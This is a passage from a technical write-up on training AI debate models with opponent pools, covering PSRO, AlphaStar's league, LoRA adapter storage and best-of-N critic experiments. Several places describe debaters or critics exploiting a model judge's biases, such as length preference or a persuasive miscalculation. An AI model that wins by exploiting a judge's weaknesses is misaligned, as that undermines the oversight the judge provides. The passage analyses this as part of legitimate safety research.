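| 30% | 33% | 65% | 38% |

The first opponent's weight is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. The other two have weights of 0.25 and 0.49, for a total of 0.75, so the learner meets the first in about 1% of games. The learner can't compensate for a weakness against one opponent by beating many others, because that opponent comes up more and more often until the learner improves. If the learner forgets how to beat an old checkpoint, its win rate against that checkpoint falls and it faces the checkpoint more often again.

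The drawback is that an opponent the learner never beats gets the largest weight. Games against it may teach the learner little, so Vinyals and colleagues weighted opponents by x(1 − x) for struggling agents. This rule gives no weight to opponents that the learner always or never beats.

The second rule also suits best-of-N selection with a judge that returns only wins and losses. Against an opponent the debater always beats, all N speeches win, so the scores don't show which is best. The quantity x(1 − x) is the variance of a win-or-loss result, so it is largest where the N scores are most likely to differ. Measurement error also affects the second rule less in close contests. If the true win rate is 50% but the developer measures 60%, x(1 − x) falls only from 0.25 to 0.24, while (1 − x)² falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

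### Choosing opponents by equilibrium

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), also takes into account how the pool members perform against one another. A policy is a complete way of playing, here a checkpoint, and a response oracle is any training procedure that finds a good response to a given mix of opponents. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) divides each round of PSRO into three phases.

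1. Complete: play the missing pairings until a table shows how every pool member does against every other.
2. Solve: use the table to calculate a probability for each member.
3. Expand: train a new model against opponents drawn with those probabilities, and add it to the pool.

As *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) explains, PSRO generalises fictitious play. Giving every member the same probability in the second phase recovers the older method. The usual choice is the Nash equilibrium of the table. Let M(i, j) be the probability that member i beats member j. In a two-player zero-sum game, a linear program finds weights σ that

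maximise v, subject to Σᵢ σᵢ·M(i, j) ≥ v for every j,

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) describes this calculation in work that uses language models to find heuristics, so the method has reached language models, though not for debate.

Duplicates don't affect the equilibrium. In the pool of eight storytellers, one quoter and one cross-examiner, picking each opponent with equal probability would select a storyteller 80% of the time. A learner could then win 64% of its debates just by becoming a quoter. The equilibrium still gives the storytellers a third of the total weight, so none of the three styles wins more than half of its debates.

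However, the equilibrium may give no weight to a strategy that loses to the rest of the pool. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* warns that models trained against equilibrium opponents can fail in situations those opponents never create. Irving and colleagues worried that a debater could become honest and forget how to answer dishonest arguments. PSRO may stop choosing dishonest checkpoints if they lose to the honest ones, and can bring them back only after a newer checkpoint has started losing to them. The theory also focuses on two-player zero-sum games, so it fits debates scored by a judge's probability better than those scored by a rubric.

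PSRO needs more measurement than prioritised sampling at first, since a pool of 20 checkpoints has 190 pairings. But stored checkpoints don't change, so their results remain valid, and a new checkpoint adds only 20 pairings. After that, prioritised sampling needs about as many debates per round as PSRO, because the learner's win rates change every time it trains.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, the system that Vinyals and colleagues built to play StarCraft II, used prioritised sampling and trained agents to find weaknesses. Its league had 12 learning agents, four for each of the game's three playable races, and stored frozen copies of them as they trained. DeepMind (2019) says all the agents started by imitating human games.

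The three main agents, which were meant to become strong players, played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against all stored players, chosen by prioritised sampling. The remaining 15% were against past main agents they could no longer beat and past exploiters. A copy of each main agent joined the league every two billion steps, and the main agents themselves never restarted.

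The three main exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents. An exploiter that won less than 20% of its games also trained against earlier, easier versions of those agents. Each exploiter joined the league once it beat all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or after four billion steps. It then restarted from the imitation-trained model, which made it more likely to find a different weakness.

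The six league exploiters trained against all stored players to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. Each joined the league after beating every player more than 70% of the time, or after two billion steps, and then had a 25% chance of restarting.

After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 players, and the final main agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Vinyals and colleagues tested the components in smaller experiments with one map and one race. The table compares rules for choosing opponents in a league of only main agents. The last column gives the learner's win rate against whichever past version it did worst against, averaged over training.

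| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, equal probabilities | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play came within 21 Elo points of the best method, but the players it trained forgot much more. Training only against past versions prevented forgetting but produced much weaker players. The pool of past versions was therefore most useful as a supplement to self-play, and Elo ratings alone would not have shown most of its benefit.

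Adding main exploiters to the half-and-half league raised the main agent's Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about three million that included at least one exploiter and about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, but the league had trained them to do so, so it is unclear how much they would have cycled without that training.

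The league also depended heavily on human play. In one experiment, an agent trained without human data reached an Elo of only 149. The full system learned from 971,000 recorded games and was penalised for departing too far from human behaviour. Training against a pool can preserve and combine strategies, but it may not produce many new ones by itself. Debaters start from models trained on a great deal of human argument, which may help, though nobody has run the equivalent test.

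### A smaller league for racing drones

A league can be smaller than AlphaStar's. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drone-racing agents for about 27 hours on a single graphics card. They saved a checkpoint every 100 training iterations, about 55 in total. Opponents came from the learner's own history with 75% probability, and otherwise from a fixed pool of 20 outsiders made up of four agents trained to fly fast while ignoring other drones and 16 checkpoints from agents that had trained together.

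Geles and colleagues chose past checkpoints by age rather than by win rate. The probability of choosing the k-th checkpoint, counting from the oldest, was proportional to k^0.9. With 55 checkpoints, the newest has a 3.4% probability and the oldest 0.09%, and the newer half supplies about three quarters of the opponents drawn from the learner's history. Unlike prioritised sampling, this rule needs no extra races, but it doesn't adjust when the learner gets worse against a particular opponent.

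In about 64,000 simulated four-drone races, agents trained only against their own history completed roughly 80% of the race on average, with an average lap of 5.06 seconds. Adding the outsiders to training raised completion and cut the average lap to 4.96 seconds. Some of that advantage may reflect familiarity, because the test opponents included agents trained by the same methods as the outsiders. When all four drones were copies of the same agent, agents trained either way completed about 90% of the race, and the advantage of training with outsiders appeared only in more crowded races. For debate, this suggests adding some opponents with a different training history, such as another company's model, since all of a debater's own checkpoints may share weaknesses.

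### A procedure for debate

The following procedure combines expert iteration with an opponent pool. It is built from known parts and does not describe a published system. The numbers are illustrative. The procedure assumes that each side writes an opening without seeing the other's, then writes one reply.

1. Start with a debater that has had supervised fine-tuning, and put a frozen copy in the pool.
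2. Freeze a copy of the current debater to generate this round's speeches.
3. Take 500 questions, and have the debater defend each of the two answers in turn. For each question and side, choose two opponents: the current copy and one pool member drawn with weight x(1 − x).
4. Sample eight openings. Play each against both opponents to the end, average the judge's two confidences in the debater's answer, and keep the best opening.
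5. Continue from that opening against each opponent separately. Sample eight replies, score them the same way, and keep the best one against each opponent.
6. Discard groups in which the scores barely differ. Fine-tune the debater on the remaining winners, computing the loss only on its own words.
7. Measure the new debater's win rate against every pool member on separate questions, then add a frozen copy of it to the pool.
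8. Return to step 2. Stop when the lowest win rate against any pool member no longer rises.

The freezing step follows *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), in which a frozen copy of a language model plays both attacker and defender in a word game before the learner trains on the results. Generating text over many turns is slow, and freezing lets the developer collect a large batch before changing any weights. Training then changes only the learner's weights, not the opponents'. The paper also found that training on speeches with negative scores could make training unstable and damage the model's general language ability. This is one reason to begin by fine-tuning only on winners.

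All candidates in a group must face the same opponents. Otherwise, a mediocre speech could score 0.8 against an old checkpoint and displace a better one that scored 0.6 against the current debater. Openings also need a score averaged over opponents because the debater writes them without knowing whom it faces. By the time the debater replies, it has read the opponent's opening and can adapt.

The debater argues both sides of each question to control for one answer being easier to defend. To control for position bias, the judge's reading order stays the same within each group but alternates between groups. If the debaters speak in sequence, each question needs four debates per opponent to cover both sides and both speaking orders.

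A win rate x measured over n independent debates has a standard error of √(x(1 − x)/n). With 100 debates, or 50 questions argued from both sides, a measured win rate of 50% is accurate to within about 10 percentage points 95% of the time, which is enough for choosing opponents with x(1 − x). Showing that a new checkpoint wins 55% rather than 50% takes about 400 debates. Vinyals and colleagues used 160 games to decide whether one agent beat another and 11,000 for each Elo rating in their smaller experiments. At 100 debates each, 20 pool members require 2,000 judged debates per round in step 7, compared with 32,000 for choosing the speeches.

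AlphaStar stored its main agents on a fixed schedule, whether or not they had improved. The same rule makes sense for debate, with a checkpoint stored after each round of expert iteration, because a round is a large enough step to justify one. Storing only checkpoints that beat their predecessors could exclude an unusual debater that loses overall but exposes a particular weakness. The exception is a checkpoint that no longer writes coherent speeches, because the learner would gain nothing from debating it.

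For the next round, the developer can either continue training the current debater on the new winning speeches alone, or restart from the supervised model and train on the winning speeches from every round, as Arnesen and colleagues did with their preference pairs. With an opponent pool, training on the older speeches also helps the debater retain its ability to answer opponents it now seldom meets.

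A developer could add an exploiter by training a second debater only against the current one, storing it once it wins 70% of its debates, and restarting it from the supervised model. This would require a second training run alongside the first. The exploiter's wins would also need closer inspection than in StarCraft II, where the rules determine the winner, because it may have exploited a weakness in the judge rather than in the debater's arguments.

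## How do small adapters make a pool of past models affordable?

A debater with eight billion weights takes up about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, so storing a full copy after each of fifty training rounds would fill 800 GB. Memory on a graphics card costs more than disk space, and an 80 GB card could hold only four of these opponents with room left to run them. Bricman therefore proposed storing just an adapter for each past version. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* for adapting one large model to many tasks.

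### How an adapter changes a model

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. At each layer, the model multiplies vectors that represent the text by matrices such as W. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W, whereas LoRA freezes W and adds a correction to its output:

h = Wx + (α/r)·BAx.

If W turns a vector of length d_in into one of length d_out, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, but training changes only A and B, which together have r·(d_in + d_out) entries. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, training changes 131,072 entries instead of 16.8 million.

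The rank r limits how complex the correction can be. Multiplying x by A reduces it to r numbers, and the correction depends only on those numbers. With r = 1, the adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed vector, the single column of B. A higher rank allows more independent corrections, and once r reaches the rank of W, the adapter can represent any change to W.

Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so the correction is initially zero and training begins from exactly the base model's behaviour. The constant α scales the correction. Because α is divided by the rank r, developers hardly need to retune the learning rate (the size of each training step) when they change the rank.

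### Fifty opponents in storage

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with seven large matrices each. In the attention block, which combines information from different parts of the text, d_in + d_out is 8,192 for two matrices and 5,120 for the other two. In the feed-forward block (or MLP), it is 18,432 for all three. An adapter on all seven therefore needs

2 × 8,192 + 2 × 5,120 + 3 × 18,432 = 81,920

weights per layer for each unit of rank, or 2.62 million for the whole model. At rank 128, which Arnesen and colleagues used, this comes to 336 million weights. At rank 16, it is 42 million.

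| What the developer stores | One opponent | Fifty opponents, with the base model if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 16 GB | 800 GB |
| Adapters of rank 128 | 0.67 GB | 50 GB |
| Adapters of rank 16 | 0.08 GB | 20 GB |

The savings grow with the size of the model. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take up 354 GB instead of 35 TB. Each adapter took up 35 MB because it had rank 4 and changed only two attention matrices per layer.

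An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so a developer who moves to a newer base model has to keep the old one to run the old opponents.

### Many opponents on one graphics card

A developer can merge an adapter into the base model by computing W + (α/r)BA once and using the sum in place of W. The merged model runs as fast as the base model, but each merged opponent is a full-sized model. The developer must either keep several of them on the GPU or repeatedly subtract one adapter and add another, which prevents different opponents from running in the same batch.

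*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by leaving the adapters unmerged. All the opponents share W, so the server computes Wx for a batch of requests together, then adds each opponent's correction. The server keeps the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies to the graphics card only those the current batch uses.

On one 80 GB card, with a seven-billion-parameter Llama model and adapters of rank 8, the unmerged server handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Separate merged copies handled 2.04 requests per second with five copies and ran out of memory with 100. With a mixture of ranks up to 64, the unmerged server slowed from 7.48 to 6.71 requests per second. In another test, swapping merged adapters was faster than leaving them unmerged when there was only one adapter, but slower when there were more than two.

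A debate pool needs many adapters in memory at once because each question may use a different opponent. Fifty rank-128 adapters and their base model would fit together on an 80 GB card, leaving about 30 GB for the debates in progress.

### One base model in several roles

The same server can run the current debater with the newest adapter and its opponents with older ones. A fine-tuned judge could be another adapter on the same base model. However, model judges tend to favour text they wrote, and sharing a base model might make this bias worse.

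With the adapter off, the server runs the original base model, which can act as the frozen reference π₀ in DPO. Online reinforcement learning often uses a reference too, subtracting a KL penalty based on β·log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) from the reward to discourage the model from drifting too far from it. Full fine-tuning requires a second 16 GB model as the reference. An adapter lets the developer run each speech through the same model twice, with the adapter on and then off, which takes extra computation but almost no extra memory.

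However, the base model isn't always the right reference. Suppose a developer trains an adapter on human debates and then continues training it on self-generated ones. Turning the adapter off restores the original Llama model, not the supervised debater. To use the supervised debater as the reference, the developer needs to save its adapter and switch to it, or merge it into the base model before training a new adapter.

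### Training takes less memory, but debates cost as much to generate

Full fine-tuning also needs memory for a gradient and the optimiser's running averages for every weight. One common arrangement uses 12 bytes per weight in total, or 96 GB for Llama 3 8B, not counting memory for the text being processed. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) similarly puts the requirement at over 100 GB for a seven-billion-weight model. With a rank-128 adapter, the frozen base takes 16 GB and the trainable weights take about 4 GB.

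The saving in computation is smaller. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by an AI company, counts three operations for each weight matrix W in full fine-tuning: computing the output, passing the error back to earlier layers, and computing the gradient for W. Each takes the same amount of computation, counted here as one unit. LoRA replaces the third with gradients for A and B, which take much less. At rank 128, the adapter has about 4% as many weights as Llama 3 8B, so a training pass takes about 2.13 units instead of 3.

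But generation takes most of the compute in the illustrative procedure for debate. Each round generates at least 58,000 speeches, including the opponents', and trains on at most 3,000. If generating a speech takes one unit of compute, generation takes 58,000 units and full fine-tuning takes 9,000. Adapters would reduce training to about 6,400 units, saving 4% of the total. Running unmerged rank-128 adapters adds about 4% to the compute for generation, which cancels almost all of that saving. Judging the debates takes the same compute with or without adapters.

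*Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern when training a small non-language model in a simulator. LoRA cut the compute for the backward pass by 43% to 50%, but collecting data took so much longer than training that the overall saving was negligible.

### Do adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning?

Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. The lab trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with a policy-gradient method, trying a range of learning rates for each set-up. Even at rank 1, LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within the noise of the experiment.

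They attribute this to how little information the rewards contain. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt, so 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems provide at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter has about three million weights. A judge's confidence, rounded to a whole percentage, could provide almost seven bits per debate, which is still very little.

Expert iteration uses a supervised loss on every token, so an adapter might have more to store. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that memorising ordinary text takes up to about one bit per token, and cites evidence that networks can store two bits per weight. If each round uses 3,000 winning speeches averaging 300 tokens, memorising fifty rounds would take up to about 45 million bits, and a rank-16 adapter could store 84 million. This rough estimate suggests that capacity wouldn't be the main problem, but it doesn't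 show that training would be equally effective.

LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning in some of the company's supervised experiments, when the dataset was too large for the adapter or the training batches were large. It also did worse when applied only to the attention matrices, even with the same number of trainable weights. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both can make adapters look worse than they are.

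This may help explain the less favourable results of Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics, using the same learning rate for every method in their main comparison. They also tried lower learning rates for LoRA, but not higher ones. In the main comparison, the model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 40.5% to 44.9% with full fine-tuning, but only to 42.5% with LoRA at rank 32. Rank 16 reached 43.9%, and rank 1 brought no improvement. DoRA, a variant that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, reached 46.6%, but on a seven-billion-weight model it beat LoRA by only 0.2 points.

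*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how much the learning rate can affect a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning, though its task was classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. After the researchers chose a separate rate for each method, LoRA rose 1.88 points to 84.45% and full fine-tuning fell 0.56 points to 84.07%. The gap was also small in *SRPO* (2026), which trained models to learn from reflections on their own attempts. A rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a mathematics exam, a difference of about half a problem out of 30.

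Reinforcement learning with a fallible judge is closer to debate. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment using PPO to learn from human feedback, in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results when they trained a model to answer medical questions, with language models scoring its answers against rubrics. With one judge, LoRA scored 0.295 on a medical benchmark and full fine-tuning scored 0.296. With a pair of judges, full fine-tuning reached 0.330 while LoRA stayed at 0.295, so LoRA improved on the untrained model by about half as much.

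With the single judge, LoRA's answers were less than half as long as those from full fine-tuning. Model judges tend to score longer answers higher, so the adapter may have limited how far the model exploited this bias. That would be useful in debate, but the shorter answers could also mean that the model changed less in every respect, including the useful ones. The result with two judges fits this second explanation.

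### A comparison on debate evidence

*OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with two other low-compute training methods on a dataset of more than 3.5 million pieces of evidence that American school and college debate teams had prepared for competition. Each piece has a "tag", a short, deliberately one-sided summary of the argument it supports, and the models had to write a similar summary from the evidence.

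Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains small changes to the vectors a model computes as it processes text, without changing the weights. Orthogonalisation edits the weights to remove a chosen direction from those vectors. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores from 0 to 100, which measure how many words a summary shares with the debaters' own tag.

| Model | Base | LoRA | ReFT | Orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
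| Mistral 7B | 27.8 | 30.1 | 29.9 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.4 | 25.7 | 27.6 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 33.8 | 37.2 | 35.9 | 34.2 |

LoRA did best on the largest model, while ReFT did better on Llama 3 8B. The amount of data mattered more than the choice of method, since Llama 3 8B scored 32.2 with a LoRA adapter trained on a million examples. GPT-4o also rated how well each summary supported its argument, and the three methods' ratings differed by at most 0.4 points out of 10 on any one model. The comparison doesn't include full fine-tuning, and none of the models had to answer an opponent, so it is weak evidence about which method would train the best debater.

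### Do opponents on one base differ enough?

A pool of opponents is useful only if they argue differently. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained a population of adapters on one frozen base, and the adapters developed different strengths. They worked on programming problems rather than debates, though, and LoRA limits how training can change the weights, which might still keep debate opponents on one base alike.

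LoRA and full fine-tuning can also produce different models even when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the resulting weight matrices have very different structures. Two debaters with the same win rate in training might therefore respond differently to an unfamiliar opponent, and training against a pool of adapters might not have the same effect as training against a pool of fully fine-tuned models.

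Shared knowledge is probably a bigger problem than shared style. If the base model misreads a certain kind of passage, all its adapters may misread it too and leave the learner's mistake unchallenged. Fully fine-tuned checkpoints would have much the same problem, because they also come from one original model.

Adding an outsider, as in drone racing, would take another 16 GB if it had eight billion weights. With the original base and fifty rank-128 adapters, the total would be about 66 GB, which still fits on an 80 GB card but leaves less memory for running debates.

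### What happens when adapters are merged?

Merging an adapter into the base after every round makes the pool harder to run. After fifty rounds, the debater would differ from the original base by the sum of fifty adapters. If each has rank 16, their combined rank could reach 800, and running that debater on the original base would take a 4.2 GB adapter. Leaving the base unchanged, training the same adapter throughout, and saving a copy after each round keeps each saved adapter at 0.08 GB.

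A developer might also want to combine several opponents into one. For two adapters with the same α and r, averaging their corrections gives ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂), which can have rank 2r and so may not fit in an adapter of the original size. Averaging the matrices separately keeps the size but gives

¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

The last two terms pair one debater's B with the other's A, although those matrices never trained together. This may do little harm with neighbouring checkpoints, whose matrices are similar, but it could disrupt adapters that trained separately.

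Even a successful merge can't replace the opponents that went into it, because fictitious play draws a different past version for each debate and a merged adapter is only one debater. Averaging the weights of a debater that quotes, one that cross-examines and one that tells stories doesn't produce a model that uses each style a third of the time. Merging is more promising as a way to create additional opponents. In Creus Castanyer and colleagues' experiments, merged adapters recovered to nearly the level of the original adapters after about 20 more training steps.

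## Does a changing opponent help more than a fixed one?

Adapters let a developer store a pool of past opponents in little space, but a debater might learn just as much from one opponent that never changes. A developer can train the debater in four ways. It can train with no opponent, so that the judge reads only its speeches. It can face a fixed opponent, such as an ordinary model told to attack whatever it reads. It can face its current self, so that its opponent improves as it does. Or it can face a population of models, either its own earlier checkpoints or other models training alongside it. A fixed opponent requires no stored checkpoints or measured win rates, so if it works as well as a population, a league isn't worth building.

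### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, compared the first two options in 2026 and approximated the third. It used the asymmetric format, in which a critic attacks a proposer's answer and a weaker model judges the exchange. In some versions the proposer also writes a rebuttal. The researchers imitated the effect of training with best-of-N selection, which let them separately control how hard they optimised the proposer and the critic.

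For each question, they sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. These texts, about 52,500 in total, cost about $500 per question. The judge answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as the proposer's score. They then worked backwards from these scores.

An invented example shows the procedure, with two solutions and two critiques of each. Each number is the judge's probability that the solution is correct.

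| Solution | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average critic | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| B (correct) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

A best-of-2 critic draws two critiques at random, possibly the same one twice, and uses the more damaging. It misses the more damaging critique only if both draws produce the less damaging one, which happens a quarter of the time. Solution A is therefore worth ¾ × 0.30 + ¼ × 0.90 = 0.45, and B is worth ¾ × 0.50 + ¼ × 0.60 = 0.53.

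The proposer then selects in the same way, drawing two solutions and keeping the one with the higher value. Against the average critic, A has the higher value, so the proposer gives the correct answer only 25% of the time, compared with 50% if it chose at random. Against the best-of-2 critic, B has the higher value, and the proposer is right 75% of the time. In this example, selection improves the proposer's accuracy only when the critic is optimised.

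With larger pools, the researchers rank the N outputs from worst (1) to best (N). Best-of-n then selects the output of rank r with probability

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below r. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected, and the chance that one of the top five is selected is 65%. With a rebuttal step, the proposer selects the best rebuttal to each critique, and the critic accounts for those rebuttals when selecting its critique.

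### A critic helped, but a better critic didn't

In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the arguments and Qwen3.6-35B judged them. The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The researchers used the correct answers to choose questions that Sonnet solved between 5% and 60% of the time and to measure accuracy, but not to select arguments.

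Without a critic, selecting solutions that convinced the judge raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the ARC puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. On the programming and Lean tasks, adding a critic countered this over-fitting to the judge, and the proposer won less often but was right more often. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and ARC puzzles, but on Lean it lowered accuracy while making the proposer more convincing.

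Longer exchanges also give the models more text to reason in. To control for this, Arcadia Alignment gave a proposer without a critic as much room to think as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and ARC puzzles, but extra thinking did better on Lean.

Optimising the critic, by using the best of 10 critiques instead of an unselected one, did not detectably change accuracy on any of the three tasks. Neither did optimising the rebuttal. Results were similar with other debaters and judges, and with 30 questions chosen more randomly.

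However, the unoptimised critic was already more useful than a single attack, because the researchers averaged the judge's scores over all the critiques of each solution. According to a follow-up comment under their post, averaging over more critiques made a large difference, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on the programming problems with a rebuttal. A debater that plays each speech against several pool members might likewise benefit mostly from a less noisy score, which it could also get by playing one fixed opponent several times.

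The effect also varied between problems. Critic optimisation helped on five of the ten programming problems, where, according to the researchers, stronger critics were better at finding a specific input on which a wrong solution failed. On another problem, even the strongest critic could not find such an input, and optimisation reduced accuracy.

In one of their examples, the "stronger" critique convinced the judge with a miscalculation. The problem asks how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network, and the proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one sample answer. For a walk starting at a middle point with one neighbour on each side, the weak critique gave an average of six steps, which matched the formula, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The strong critique gave four steps for the same case and called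 the formula wrong, and the judge then gave the solution a 0% chance. The true average is five: one step to the first neighbour, then four more on average to reach the other. The formula was therefore wrong, but so were both critiques' calculations. Selecting critiques by their effect on the judge rewards a persuasive error as much as a sound refutation.

### Why training might give a different result

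Arcadia Alignment leaves open the possibility that optimising the critic helps. As selection gets stronger, the results depend on fewer of the sampled texts, so the estimates become noisier and the experiment could have missed a small benefit. In some cases, a fixed critic and rebuttal had also already brought the proposer close to the highest accuracy it could reach, which left little room for improvement. A better critic should matter most once the proposer has learned to beat the fixed one, and selection at this strength had not clearly brought the proposer to that point.

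The largest difference between best-of-N and training is that best-of-N starts afresh on every question. Suppose a fixed critic stops objecting when a solution lists three edge cases as "already checked". Best-of-N might select a solution with such a list when one happens to appear, but training would teach the proposer to write the list every time. A fixed critic would keep accepting the list, while one trained alongside the proposer could learn to check it. The critics were also at a disadvantage because the researchers turned off their hidden reasoning to save money. The critics often named several false flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to doubt them.

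The selection seems to have been strong enough to be informative, since it raised the proposer's win rate by more than 20 points and sometimes produced visible over-fitting. The researchers also argue that training with a protocol can work only if the protocol shows benefits under best-of-N. By that standard, the null result counts against training the critic. But best-of-10 only picks among attacks that the prompted critic already writes, so it provides little evidence about an opponent that learns new ones.

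### Self-play in language games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) did change the weights, using reinforcement learning to train language models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck) and a simple trading negotiation. The learner's opponent was its current self, a player that moved at random, or one of two fixed models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite.

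Training against the random player made the learner worse. The learner improved at first against the fixed models, then levelled off. Self-play brought larger gains, and these extended beyond games. After self-play on all three games, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, up from 34.0%. Fine-tuning on 25,000 winning game records from a larger model raised the average only to 39.7%.

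Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained against a fixed opponent eventually exploits that opponent's habits instead of learning to reason. They support this with the following win rates.

| Training step | Trained against Gemini, playing Gemini | Self-play, playing itself 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

These figures fit their explanation, but also others. Ordinary learning would also raise the win rate against Gemini. The steady results in self-play could reflect a lot of progress or none. If the learner beat its slightly earlier self 51.7% of the time throughout, and the gains added up as Elo ratings assume, the model at step 384 would beat the original about 84% of the time. But the table could look the same if the model were cycling through the same strategies without improving overall. The results on other games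 and on the reasoning tests are therefore better evidence for self-play.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a changing opponent from the effect of the opponent's strength. At step 16, the learner lost every game to Gemini, so it had little to learn from, while the random player was too easy to beat. In self-play, the opponent is always at the learner's level, and a fixed opponent of similar strength might have closed part of the gap.

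Self-play needed a correction to work at all. One model plays both seats, and in tic-tac-toe, for example, the player who moves first has an advantage. As with proposers and critics, a shared average would reward one seat for its position. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average b for each seat in each game. After a game with result R (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), they update

b ← 0.95·b + 0.05·R,

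and train on R − b. Suppose the first player's average is 0.3. A win moves it to 0.335 and earns a training signal of +0.67, while a loss moves it to 0.235 and earns −1.24, because losing from the better seat is more surprising. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. Debaters who speak in sequence, before a judge with a position bias, might need the same correction, so a failed self-play run wouldn't necessarily show that self-play is a bad idea.

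Results were more modest in negotiation, the game closest to debate. Self-play on negotiation alone raised a model's win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash from 15.6% to 39.1%, but an instruction-tuned model with no training on the game won 46.2% of the time. Most debate models start from instruction-tuned models, so they may gain less from self-play.

*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) also compares opponents for language models in strategic games and finds self-play the most effective, with a final win rate of 54.76% against GPT-4. But according to *GameSmith* (2026), several of the main self-play projects, including that of Liu and colleagues, each trained on only one to six hand-written games. The rules of a game also determine who won, so a learner can win by exploiting its opponent's weaknesses but not a judge's.

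### A population against a single model

Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared a population of adapters with one model that plays both "teacher" and "student". The teacher writes a short program, and the student has to work out its input, its output or the program itself. A computer runs the code to check the answer. The teacher's reward is the share of the student's attempts that fail, or zero if all of them fail, so it is highest for problems that the student solves only occasionally. Prioritised sampling, adapted from AlphaStar, pairs teachers with students of similar strength.

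When one adapter played both teacher and student, it settled on problems that it could easily write and solve. By step 100, one of its problems was a program that multiplied a number by three. With separate teachers and students, the programs grew longer and more complex, and the students' success rate rose and fell as each side caught up with the other.

The table gives average scores, in percent, on three programming tests and seven mathematics tests. Where the roles are separate, the scores are the students'.

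| Training | Programming | Mathematics | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| One adapter in both roles | 54.5 | 37.1 | 42.3 |
| One teacher, one student | 57.1 | 40.4 | 45.4 |
| Four teachers, four students | 58.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| Eight teachers, eight students (half as many steps) | 56.8 | 36.4 | 42.5 |

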